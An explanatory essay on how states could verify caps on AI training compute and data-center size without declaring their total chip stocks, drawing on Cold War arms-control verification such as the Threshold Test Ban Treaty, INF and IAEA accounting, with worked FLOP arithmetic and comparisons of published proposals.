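# Verifying that AI limits are not exceeded without declaring total computing power

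## What a threshold check asks, and what it leaves undisclosed

Researchers have proposed international agreements that would cap the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system, or ban some kinds of AI altogether. A state that signs one will want to verify that the others are complying. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a technical paper on monitoring data centers, quotes US Vice President JD Vance as saying he did not know whether the United States would pause dangerous AI development, because China might not pause as well.

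Suppose the United States and China agree that neither will train an AI system with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. To verify this, each state could list every specialized AI chip it holds and the address of every building that houses them, then let inspectors count the chips. Alternatively, each could keep those lists secret and show only that none of its training efforts exceeded 10^25 operations. The second method checks the same limit and reveals much less to a rival, but it also leaves the rival with much less evidence for checking the other state's claims.

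A full inventory is a list of chips and their addresses that is open to inspection. A threshold check shows only whether a quantity is above or below an agreed limit. The inspecting state checks whether the inspected state is complying, and in a mutual agreement each country has both roles.

A numerical limit does not determine what kind of evidence the parties will exchange. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the scale of AI training and verify the cap by tracking AI chips. Although their rule sets only a threshold, verifying it would involve something close to a full inventory of those chips.

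### What the numbers count

A developer produces a modern AI model in a training run, a long computation in which AI chips process enormous amounts of data and adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs improve. AI chips are processors built to do simple arithmetic in bulk. Thousands of them are wired together in a data center, a building that provides the power and cooling they need.

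A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic operation, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it took. The speed of a chip or a whole site is measured in FLOP/s, or operations per second. The two units differ as kilometers and kilometers per hour do, but people often confuse them, partly because the abbreviations look alike. Since states own many kinds of chip, analysts convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a 2022 model) that would have the same computing speed. A site with 5,000 chips that are each twice as fast as an H100 holds 10,000 H100-equivalents.

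An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 FLOP/s at the numerical precision common in training. The size of a run then follows from a short product:

total FLOP = number of H100-equivalents × 10^15 FLOP/s × share of top speed achieved × seconds

Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so 40 percent of top speed is a reasonable assumption for a large run. At that rate, 10^25 FLOP takes about 290,000 H100-days. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could perform that much computation in about three days, and a site with 10,000 in about a month. A site with about 800 could still do it in a year.

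Proposals focus on computing power, or "compute", because the other ingredients of AI, data and algorithms, are easy to copy and therefore hard to control. Chips are physical objects. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a six-page brief by independent scientists, this means that large clusters of them are detectable, outsiders can measure them, and a government can restrict who gets them. One company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced chips. The brief also reports that training compute has doubled roughly every six months over the past decade. At that rate, it would grow quickly relative to any fixed figure in a treaty.

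### Three claims an agreement can check

An agreement might require a state to show that no training run exceeded a limit in FLOP. Compliance depends on how long the chips ran and what they ran. A site can have more than enough chips for a forbidden run but use them all for inference (answering customers' queries). Inspectors can't distinguish the two by counting chips, so they need some evidence of how the chips were used.

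Alternatively, the agreement might cap each site's computing capacity, measured in FLOP/s or H100-equivalents. Inspectors can in principle check this without knowing anything about what the chips compute. However, a site limit constrains training only loosely. Ten thousand H100-equivalents running for a year at 40 percent of top speed perform about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, about 13 times the run limit in the example above, while a far larger site would break the rule even if it never trained anything.

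The remaining kind of claim is that a banned activity is not happening. Verifying it requires an absence check, which tests whether a forbidden object or activity is absent from a given place. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, gives two examples of such claims: that a state is not using civilian computing resources for military purposes, and that it is not building a superintelligence. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) covers restrictions on research itself, which is even less tangible, and warns that work on verification could also guide evaders.

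Absence checks are technically the weakest. There is no number to measure, so the parties must first agree on what the activity looks like from outside, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that even developers struggle to verify many properties of their own models. In the same brief, the Board lists the amount of compute at a site, its rough location and its division between training and inference among the things outsiders could verify today or in the near future. That is a good reason to write a limit as a quantity where possible, even if the parties' real fear is a capability.

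### One site, or every site

Inspectors who spend a week at a data center may be convinced that it complies, but they learn nothing about other sites. The rival needs assurance that no run anywhere passed the limit. That requires showing both that every declared site (one that the state reported under the agreement) complies and that there is no undeclared site where a violation could take place. Assurance on the second point is called completeness.

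Threshold checks make the first part cheaper to grant, because the inspected state gives away less at each site. They do little for completeness and can make it harder. With a full inventory, the inspecting state can subtract. Suppose it has good reason to think a rival has acquired a million H100-equivalents over the years, and inspectors count 970,000. The missing 30,000 could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in about ten days, so the gap is grounds for an urgent question. If the rival never states a total, there is nothing to subtract from. (The subtraction is only as good as the supply figure, of course, and smuggling or domestic production can spoil that.)

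A limit makes this easier because inspectors need to find only concentrations of chips large enough to break it, not every chip in the country. How much easier depends on how the limit compares with what outsiders can detect. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification and enforcement methods, treats a facility of 10,000 H100-equivalents as detectable, but notes that this figure rests on a single analysis that does not show how small a detectable facility can be. The survey also says that active concealment needs more study. By the arithmetic above, an undeclared site of 5,000 H100-equivalents would need about two months to pass 10^25 FLOP. A site limit of 100,000 H100-equivalents would leave a much larger margin for detection.

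Some of the relevant sites may also lie outside the state's borders, because developers can rent capacity in another country. The UN Scientific Advisory Board raises this workaround as an objection to schemes that depend on tracking hardware shipments. The claim that "there are no other sites" therefore has to cover sites that the inspected state's companies use abroad, where a government that has not joined the agreement may have no duty to admit inspectors.

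Most of the difficulty in checking AI limits comes from completeness. A clever measurement at a known site, however precise, leaves it untouched.

### What a rival could learn

Access that lets a state show its compliance can also reveal its weaknesses to a rival. For example, inspectors who can count chips can also note which substation powers the building. The UN Scientific Advisory Board calls this the "transparency-security tradeoff" and considers it most acute where basic facts, such as location or computing capacity, could reveal other strategic information. Political scientists have formally modeled the same tradeoff for arms control. In AI, the same buildings hold both state and company secrets. According to Harack, states worry that others will exploit vulnerabilities in their industrial or military systems, and companies worry that competitors will obtain the insights that give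 them an advantage.

The secrets at stake differ a good deal in how far a threshold check could spare them.

| Secret | Why a rival would want it | Under a threshold check |
|---|---|---|
| Total stock of chips | To judge who is ahead and how much to build in reply | Mostly spared |
| Location of sites | To choose targets for sabotage or missiles | Spared only for sites too small to matter |
| Speed of mobilization | To estimate how soon civilian chips could serve a military or banned project | Largely spared, since it depends on the total |
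| Bottlenecks, such as power or networking equipment | To aim export controls or sabotage at the scarcest part | Spared if inspectors need no supply or power records |
| Military use | To infer what the armed forces do with AI | At risk wherever the agreement covers military sites |
| Training methods | To copy them, or to learn how efficient they are | Spared by a site limit, at risk under a run limit |

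A threshold check most clearly helps a state keep its total computing power secret. The state can show that each of its sites is under 100,000 H100-equivalents without revealing how many such sites it could fill. The check is much less promising for keeping locations secret, because inspectors need to know where a site is to visit it, though a rival with satellites has probably already found the largest data centers.

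An inventory of chips, however exhaustive, reveals nothing about how a company trains its models. Evidence that a run stayed under 10^25 FLOP has to come from the work the chips did, which is much closer to the company's real secrets. So a run limit may alarm a developer more than a full inventory would, even while it alarms a defense ministry less. Tamper-detecting meters described by the UN Scientific Advisory Board might reduce this exposure. Fitted to existing hardware, they record each chip's energy use and the traffic between chips but cannot report the content of the computation. This protects the developer's methods, but it also means the inspecting state must infer from power and traffic whether the chips are being used for training at all.

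Even a yes-or-no answer allows collateral inference, meaning that the inspecting state can work out more than the fact of compliance. A passed check shows that the site's capacity is no higher than the limit. If the inspecting state could keep choosing new limits, each answer could halve the range of possible values, and ten answers could narrow it about a thousandfold. A threshold check therefore keeps a quantity secret only if the parties fix the limit in advance and don't change it. The inspecting state can also draw inferences from the site's cooling towers, its transformer ratings and the number of days the inspection took.

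Human inspectors make all this worse because they can't forget what else they see during an inspection. Harack argues that software can do better. With privacy-preserving techniques, the inspected state runs an agreed program on its private data, and the inspecting state receives the result along with assurance that the right program ran on the right data. Both sides can read the program beforehand to confirm that it transmits nothing else. The nonprofit OpenMined has demonstrated a version of this with the UK's AI Security Institute and the developer Anthropic. The parties inspected the code before it ran on private data from several organizations. The idea also has supporters in China. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong writes that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing anything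 about a model's weights or data.

However, the protection has not been tested against a determined great power. The demonstration used confidential computing, in which hardware shields data during processing. Harack thinks this is good enough for commercial models but would not rely on it against a serious effort by the United States or China. For verification features built into the chips themselves, the UN Scientific Advisory Board reports expert estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. And a program that reports accurately on the data it receives cannot detect whether the state has withheld another site's records.

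### The US-Chinese talks as of December 2026

In September 2026 the United States and China set up an AI dialogue, which Washington calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue, with a further exchange due by November. They also agreed to form a channel for reporting incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that neither has a verification mechanism and classes both as confidence-building measures, not arms control. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19. US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said they agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement included this. The next day Trump announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting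 with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would contain or when negotiations would start. At the same summit, Trump had said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. The two countries also still disagree over chips. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips on November 16, and that two Chinese ministries objected.

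Experts have gone further than their governments. On November 24 the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers on how to turn broad goals for governing AI into concrete claims that another party can check. The paper describes three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. It notes that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research, testing, and engagement with public authorities and industry. The US and Chinese governments have not announced a limit on training runs or on sites, a duty to declare chips, or any right of inspection. They have not publicly chosen between a full inventory and threshold checks because they have not yet agreed on anything for either method to verify.

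## Earlier treaties that checked a limit or an absence instead of counting stocks

No state has yet accepted a limit on AI, so evidence about how to check one has to come from older arms control. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union limited several kinds of weapon without showing each other everything they had. They measured explosions, photographed missile silos from orbit and scanned missiles at a factory gate. The best documented of these agreements limited the size of nuclear tests, and its text sets out exactly what each side could and could not measure.

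### The Threshold Test Ban Treaty

A 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left out underground tests, partly because the parties could not agree on how many inspections a complete ban would require. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited underground weapon tests above 150 kilotons from March 31, 1976. That limit is about ten times the yield, or energy released, of the Hiroshima bomb. The treaty did not require either country to disclose how many warheads it owned.

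Negotiators wrote the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in only about three weeks. According to *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974-76* (2007), a recollection of the talks, they printed the finished text on special treaty paper with a blank for the limit. Van der Vink and Paine (1993) report in *The Politics of Verification* that the director of the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons, and that Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Before the Soviets could answer, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger raised the proposal to 150 because the defense secretary insisted on at least that much. Seismic stations abroad could have monitored any of the three limits. Van der Vink and Paine think 150 was most likely chosen because it interfered least with the American weapons program and removed a possible Soviet advantage in large tests, which the United States could no longer conduct in Nevada without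 damaging Las Vegas.

The treaty also gave both sides almost two years before the limit began. The United States used the time to test warhead prototypes at roughly two to seven times the future limit, and it assumed the Soviets were doing the same. So the limit was easy to verify but constrained fairly little.

### Measuring a test from abroad

At first each side relied mainly on seismometers outside the other's territory. Stations around the world can readily detect and identify a 150-kiloton explosion, so nobody worried much about missing one. The difficulty was measuring its size. Analysts average the strength of the waves at many stations to obtain a magnitude, M, and convert it to a yield in kilotons, q, with a formula fitted to explosions of known size:

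M = A + B log q + bias correction

A and B are constants. The correction is needed because rock absorbs seismic waves differently from place to place. The hot rock deep under the Nevada test site absorbs much more than the rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan, so a Soviet test looked larger than an American test of the same yield. The United States had known about this problem since the mid-1960s. In 1965 it set off an 80-kiloton explosion under an Alaskan island, and the Nevada formula put the yield at 300 kilotons.

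The treaty's original protocol would have reduced the error by requiring each side to give the other the yields of two past tests in each geologically distinct area. But the United States did not ratify the treaty until 1990, and the exchange happened only in 1988. Meanwhile, the US Air Force's monitoring center reported Soviet tests well above the limit. In 1977 its scientific reviewers unanimously agreed that the formula needed correcting, but they chose a correction about half as large as the data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet explosions. From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Van der Vink and Paine find that, with the best correction, a few Soviet tests still appear to exceed 150 kilotons, but no more than random error would produce if every test had been legal. They write as critics of the Reagan administration, and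 Paine worked for an advocacy group, the Natural Resources Defense Council. But the Air Force's own reviewers had conceded the bias, and several later reviews found no technical basis for the accusations.

The same dispute produced a mistake that could easily recur with AI. US officials described seismic estimates as accurate to within a factor of two. This meant that 95 out of 100 estimates of a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defense Department witnesses told Congress that the Soviets could therefore test at twice the limit, at least occasionally. However, a 300-kiloton explosion has only one chance in 40 of registering at 150 or less, and a cheater can't choose the direction of the error. A 200-kiloton test might register as 250. Lamb (1988), in *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods*, puts the chance that two 300-kiloton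 tests would both appear legal at one in 1,600. (That multiplication assumes that the errors are independent. A wrong correction for the rock would recur in every test.)

The Nixon and Ford administrations had considered the factor of two good enough. They expected to detect a sustained program of large tests, and they did not think a single inaccurately measured test would bring much military advantage. Since weapon designers cannot predict a yield exactly, the parties also allowed one or two slight, unintentional breaches a year under what became known as the "whoops" clause.

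### Measuring a test on site

President Reagan wanted a measurement at the test site, and the protocol that entered into force with the treaty in December 1990 provided for one. The hydrodynamic method works because a larger explosion drives a faster shock wave through the surrounding rock. Workers lower a cable into a second hole, drilled about 11 meters from the one that contains the bomb. In the American version, CORRTEX, a recorder sends electrical pulses down the cable and times their return. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes and shortens the cable, so the pulses come back sooner. Their return times show how far the shock wave had traveled at each moment over a few milliseconds.

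One way to turn that record into a yield is to compare it with an earlier explosion in the same kind of rock. If the shock wave from one kiloton reaches a radius f(t) at time t, then the shock wave from W kilotons reaches

R(t) = W^(1/3) × f(t / W^(1/3))

The shock wave from a 125-kiloton explosion, for instance, takes five times as long to reach five times the radius as the wave from a one-kiloton explosion. Analysts look for the yield W that best fits the recorded curve. The estimate is very sensitive to the test's layout. For yields near 150 kilotons, a one-meter error in the distance between the bomb and the point where the shock crushes the cable changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons. The protocol therefore regulates the width of the holes, the length of the canister that holds the bomb and the density of the material that fills the gaps.

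The State Department expected CORRTEX, the on-site method, to be accurate to within a factor of 1.3 at the main Soviet site. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, concluded in 1988 that well-calibrated seismic measurements would be about as accurate. In a joint experiment in Nevada that year, CORRTEX measured the yield of an American test at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit, while the Soviets' distant seismometers measured it at 140. The American ambassador said that the test was clearly legal and that neither side had a problem with it. Even an on-site measurement could not show by itself whether a test near the limit complied, so the parties had to agree on how much error to tolerate.

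### What the protocol disclosed and what it protected

Under the protocol, inspection rights began well below the limit. If a state planned a test of more than 35 kilotons, the other state could send inspectors to examine the rock and the conditions of the test. If the planned test was above 50 kilotons, the other state could also measure the yield, with cables in the ground or with instruments at designated seismic stations in the testing country. The testing state had to give at least 200 days' notice, with the date, location, depth and type of rock. The only information it gave about the yield was whether it would exceed 35 kilotons and whether it would exceed 50.

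Those answers were strict threshold checks, but the measurements that could follow were not, because they gave the other side an estimate of the actual yield. The other side therefore learned more about large tests than about small ones. The wide gap between 50 and 150 kilotons also made it hard for a state to avoid measurement by giving a false answer. If seismic estimates are accurate to within a factor of two, a 150-kiloton explosion has only about one chance in a thousand of registering at 50 or less. In the first five years, declaring no large tests would not prevent measurement either. If a state carried out fewer than two tests above 50 kilotons in any of those years, the protocol let the other side make hydrodynamic measurements of two of its largest tests.

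The parties had to keep the measuring equipment from collecting too much information. Chemical analysis of the debris can also determine a yield, but Lamb explains that experts do not usually consider it for treaties because it can reveal the weapon's design. The cables in the second hole would tend to pick up the explosion's electromagnetic pulse, and a detailed analysis of the pulse would also reveal the weapon's design and performance.

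The solution was an "anti-intrusiveness device" in each cable, which interrupted any signal unrelated to the yield. The testing state supplied it, choosing from models that both sides had approved. Both could try it out beforehand, but each could touch it only while the other watched. Once everyone had left the area before the explosion, the testing state alone controlled the device. Afterwards the inspectors made two identical copies of the recorded data. The testing state picked one, and the inspectors kept only the other. The testing state's staff also operated the cameras for the inspectors' photographs.

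This resembles the software arrangement that Harack recommends for AI, in which both sides read a program before it runs on private data. In each case the parties agree beforehand on what may leave the site, and then both examine the filter. Inspections under the test-ban arrangement were still intrusive. Foreign personnel might have to spend about ten weeks at a test site, where they could watch the preparations. The United States studied this risk and decided it was acceptable.

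Inspectors could not use cables to find a secret test, because they had to know where to drill. To help ensure that no test was missed, the parties relied on seismic stations worldwide and on a rule that each country could test only at sites named in the protocol. There was one in Nevada and two in the Soviet Union, at Semipalatinsk and Novaya Zemlya. A country had to give 12 months' notice before opening another. Any underground nuclear explosion at a named site counted as a weapon test, so the parties never had to argue about its purpose. Elsewhere, a state could still use nuclear explosions for industrial work such as excavation. A companion treaty of 1976 applied the same 150-kiloton limit to each of these explosions so that a state could not evade it by passing off a weapon test as engineering.

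The definitions closed smaller loopholes. Several explosions set off within a tenth of a second and inside a circle two kilometers across counted as one test, with their yields added together. A state also had to agree on verification with the other state before conducting a test above 35 kilotons in a very large underground cavity, which can muffle the seismic signal.

### Counting silos and telling missiles apart

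In 1972, the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced a freeze on long-range missile launchers, which are the silos and submarine tubes that fire the missiles. The Soviet side supplied no figures for its launchers, so the United States relied on satellites to count them. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that satellites made the freeze possible, since negotiations over a similar one had failed in 1964, before satellite surveillance was good enough.

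The 1972 SALT I interim agreement limited missile silos rather than the missiles themselves, so satellites could check it without seeing inside a factory. Silos are large and fixed in place, which makes them easy to count from above. Satellites could not show how many spare missiles were in storage or how many warheads each missile carried. SALT II, signed in 1979, set separate limits for more kinds of weapon, and the two governments supplemented their satellites with agreed data on how many of each kind they had. The earlier freeze had not needed such data because it covered one visible class of object, but the more detailed limits required the parties to agree on which objects belonged in which class.

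Satellites were much less useful for verifying the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which eliminated a class of land-based missiles. These missiles were smaller and traveled on mobile launchers that could move at night. The United States first proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections of missile-related facilities. The Soviets refused, and American officials eventually concluded that they could not accept the proposal either, because it would have given Soviet inspectors access to stealth technology, radar and industrial processes.

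Later talks replaced this with a narrower check. The United States proposed intrusive inspections at only one production facility, and devised a sensor to show whether a missile leaving the plant was the banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. In practice, inspectors used imaging at the factory and neutron measurements at missile bases. Warheads emit neutrons, so a detector can distinguish a missile carrying several warheads from one carrying a single warhead.

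The INF check comes closest to what designers want for AI, because the inspecting state learned little more than that a permitted missile was not a banned one. But it worked only because the two missiles were physically different. It also covered only missiles that went past the sensor, so each side still had to rely on its own intelligence gathering to be confident that no second factory was making banned missiles.

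### Showing that a warhead is absent

New START, a treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons until it expired in February 2026, included an absence check. If the host declared that an object at a base was non-nuclear, inspectors could test the claim with a radiation detector, without needing to learn what the object was. This check supplemented an extensive exchange of data on each side's forces and did not replace an inventory. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) later staged a field experiment at Menzingen, Switzerland, on verifying that a site contains no nuclear weapons. Such an experiment can show whether the procedures are practical, but volunteers following a script are a much easier test than a government hiding a weapon.

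A negative reading applies to one object at one time. If inspectors find no warhead in a bunker on Monday, the host could bring one in on Tuesday, so checking for absence requires repeated visits or monitoring the entrance. Warheads emit radiation whether or not anyone is using them, but a chip carries no comparable trace of what it computed last week.

### When only a full inventory will do

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, counts everything. A bomb needs only a few kilograms of plutonium, while a large civilian program may handle many tons. A diversion too small to notice from outside could therefore be enough for a weapon. States declare their material, and inspectors audit it much as an accountant audits a warehouse:

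material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

If the result is larger than measurement error can explain, the inspectors investigate. The calculation requires a declared opening stock, which a threshold check is supposed to avoid.

Whether verifying an AI limit is more like accounting for plutonium or detecting nuclear tests depends on how low the limit is. A state with a million H100-equivalents could complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP in a year by diverting about 800 of them, less than 0.1 percent of its stock, and they would fit in an ordinary server room. A run of 10^27 FLOP would need about 79,000 for a year, or 8 percent of the stock, and outsiders would be much more likely to notice a site of that size. A low limit on training runs therefore creates the problem the IAEA faces, which is detecting a small diversion from a large stock. It is hard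 to see how a state could be confident of a rival's compliance without something close to the IAEA's system of accounting for the whole stock.

### Which conditions hold for data centers

The older checks worked best on objects that were large and slow to build. Between the world wars, the Washington and London naval treaties limited the size, total tonnage and gun caliber of large warships without inspections. Coe and Vaynman report that the British Admiralty thought inspections of ship numbers and gun sizes unnecessary, because shipyards built these ships in the open over several years and spies could easily see them. Espionage could not detect small excesses in tonnage, but governments did not think those mattered.

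A very large data center is also conspicuous, which favors a limit on the size of sites. But a data center's capacity is less fixed than that of a single-missile silo. An operator can replace the chips with faster ones that use the same amount of power, and the site could then exceed a limit on computing capacity while looking the same from above.

AI training also lacks a signal like the seismic waves from a nuclear explosion. Those waves crossed borders, the testing state could not stop them, and their strength depended on the explosion's yield, which the treaty limited. The recordings also lasted, so scientists could correct their estimates of Soviet yields years later. A training run uses a great deal of electricity and gives off heat, but so do the same chips when they answer customers' queries. A run lasts for weeks or months, so inspectors have more chances to notice it than a test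 that lasts a fraction of a second. If they miss it, though, most of the evidence is in records that the inspected state controls.

The test ban also named three sites, and the INF Treaty's factory check began with one plant, whereas AI computing is spread over many commercial buildings in many countries, some of which rent capacity to foreign customers. An agreement could copy the test-ban rule and confine large training runs to a few named sites, where any sufficiently large computation would count as training whatever its operator called it. That would spare inspectors many arguments about purpose. It would not show that other buildings were used only for permitted work, because there is no equivalent of a seismic network to detect a training run elsewhere.

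The closest historical parallel to this last problem is the failure to limit air forces, which the same powers that limited battleships discussed without reaching an agreement. Factories that built commercial aircraft could quickly switch to military production, and the United States ruled out direct limits because nobody could verify where the civilian industry ended. Data centers pose a harder problem, since an operator can switch from permitted to banned work by loading different software.

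Inspectors managed to separate civilian from military aviation in one country, Germany, which the Allies kept under constant supervision after the First World War. Both the British and the French believed that the supervision worked, but Germany had to accept it because it had lost the war. When the great powers discussed inspections that would apply to themselves, Britain refused, partly because it did not want France to discover how small British weapons stocks were.

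## Writing a limit that can be checked

The negotiators of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty could leave the number blank until the last moment because seismic stations could have monitored any yield they were considering. The drafters of an AI agreement have less freedom because both the unit and the size of the limit determine what inspectors will need to see.

### What each kind of limit makes a state reveal

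In *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), Wasil, Reed and colleagues expect an agreement to prohibit training runs that exceed a FLOP limit and data centers that exceed a limit on computing capacity or networking. A networking limit restricts how fast chips can exchange data, which they must do constantly during a large training run.

To show that a site is under a capacity limit, a state has to reveal the site's location and roughly how many chips of each type it holds. It could reveal less by showing only how much electricity the site can draw, which caps its computing speed. But Wasil and colleagues caution that estimates from energy use may catch only large violations.

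A run limit exposes different secrets depending on how the parties estimate the run's size. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describe two methods. One works from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by their useful speed and running time. The other works from the model:

FLOP = 6 × number of weights × number of tokens in the training data

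A token is a word or part of a word. Processing one takes about two operations per weight, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. For models that use only some of their weights at a time, only the active weights count. According to Erben and colleagues, the two estimates differ by at most a factor of two.

They recommend the hardware method for regulators, partly because developers usually consider chip counts and running times less sensitive than a model's design. A government that wants to hide its total computing power would rather disclose the number of weights and tokens, which shows how large a run was but not how many chips performed it.

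Limits on a named activity need the most revealing evidence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could test a data center for that. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so their draft limits FLOP instead. Under the draft, any unauthorized AI development above the limits is also presumed to aim at superintelligence. The test ban avoided arguments about purpose in the same way, by counting every nuclear explosion at a named site as a weapon test.

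The draft does keep one rule about activities. The larger permitted runs may use only training methods on an approved list, and inspectors can't check that without reading the developer's code.

### A ban, a duty to declare, or both

Existing laws use FLOP thresholds mainly to decide which developers must report to the government. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a "systemic risk", and its developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Heim and Koessler (2024) defend this use in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They argue that computing power is only a crude proxy for what a model can do and an even cruder one for risk, so a threshold should serve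 as a first filter, followed by closer evaluation to determine what precautions a model needs.

A ban at a FLOP threshold doesn't allow for that closer evaluation. If a harmless model exceeds the threshold, a reporting rule creates some paperwork for the developer, while a ban prevents it from training the model. Scher and colleagues accept this because they think allowing a dangerous model could be fatal and nobody knows how much training would produce one.

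For a state that wants to keep secrets, though, a ban can be the milder rule. The state has to show that no run exceeded the limit, but it does not have to announce runs below it. If it must declare large runs instead, a rival learns when each one will start and how big it is. Over a few years, the rival could reconstruct much of the state's AI program from these declarations.

With only a ban, inspectors may have nothing to examine until a state has already broken it. A lower threshold for declaring runs gives them earlier notice. If developers must declare any run above 1 percent of the banned size, a run that would take 100 days to reach the banned size at a steady computing speed crosses the declaration threshold after one day. The test ban likewise granted inspection rights that began well below its limit.

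### The limits in published proposals

*How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals and finds that four of them specify thresholds. One is the draft by Scher and colleagues. The other three, all from 2025, are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The figures for those three come from the survey. The H100-equivalents are based on 10^15 FLOP/s per chip.

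| Proposal | Banned runs | Runs that need a license or monitoring | Banned sites | Sites that need a license or monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Above 10^25 FLOP | None specified | None specified | None specified |
| Scher and colleagues | Above 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 for post-training | Above 10^22 FLOP | None specified | Above 16 H100-equivalents |
| Miotti and colleagues | Above 10^27 FLOP | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^19 FLOP/s (10,000 H100-equivalents) | Above 10^17 FLOP/s (100) |
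| Aguirre | Above 10^27 FLOP | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^20 FLOP/s (100,000 H100-equivalents) | Above 10^18 FLOP/s (1,000) |

The strictest ban has a threshold a thousand times lower than the loosest. Scher and colleagues deliberately set theirs below the size of training runs companies had already completed. The Chinese developer DeepSeek, for example, used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train its V3 model.

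The draft agreement bans training any model with more than 10^24 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer must report its plans before it starts and give officials supervised access to all the training code and data. It also needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either country can refuse. The inspectors may not take data or storage devices away, but the agreement's technical body can demand copies of the model during and after training, and can order a pause. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need neither a report nor approval.

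The ban on post-training, which is any further training of an existing model, starts at a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. An agreement can't take back downloaded copies, but it can forbid people to improve them with large amounts of further training.

The hundredfold gap between trigger and ban is much wider than it needs to be to allow for measurement error. If estimates are accurate to within a factor of two, a trigger at a tenth of the banned size would leave a comfortable margin. A run that would reach the banned size in 100 days would pass this trigger on the tenth day, leaving 90 days to stop it. Scher and colleagues want to watch smaller runs to learn whether training methods are improving despite the ban. Some of the disclosure in their draft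 therefore serves to track AI progress, and a drafter who wanted only to verify the ban could ask for less.

The draft also requires each state, within 120 days, to move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into a declared facility and submit a register of the chips, with their locations, types, quantities, serial numbers where available, and network connections. The state must then update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chips.

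### When a site cap can stand in for a run cap

The drafters could spare states much of this disclosure by capping the size of each site, if the cap made forbidden runs impossible. Inspectors would then not need to know what a site computes. Whether a cap does this depends on how long a forbidden run would take at the largest permitted site.

The table below shows the shortest possible times, with every chip at top speed throughout, because treaty drafters should not count on an evader wasting 60 percent of its capacity. At 40 percent of top speed, each run would take two and a half times as long. A run of 10^26 FLOP, for example, would then take about 2.9 million chip-days, or 29 days on 100,000 H100s.

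| Capacity of the site | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100-equivalents | 2 years | 20 years | 200 years | 2,000 years |
| 10^17 FLOP/s (100) | 116 days | 3.2 years | 32 years | 317 years |
| 10^18 FLOP/s (1,000) | 12 days | 116 days | 3.2 years | 32 years |
| 10^19 FLOP/s (10,000) | 28 hours | 12 days | 116 days | 3.2 years |
| 10^20 FLOP/s (100,000) | 3 hours | 28 hours | 12 days | 116 days |

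Miotti and colleagues propose banning runs above 10^27 FLOP and capping each site at 10^19 FLOP/s. Enforcing the cap would largely enforce the ban, because a site at the cap would need more than three years to exceed 10^27 FLOP. Aguirre proposes the same ban but a site cap ten times higher. A site at that cap could break the ban in 116 days, so inspectors would need evidence of what it had been computing. At the lower tiers, the largest site that needs no license would take 3.2 years to complete a run that needs one under Miotti and colleagues' plan, and 116 days under Aguirre's.

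The general rule is a simple division:

highest safe site cap = run limit ÷ longest run that the parties consider plausible

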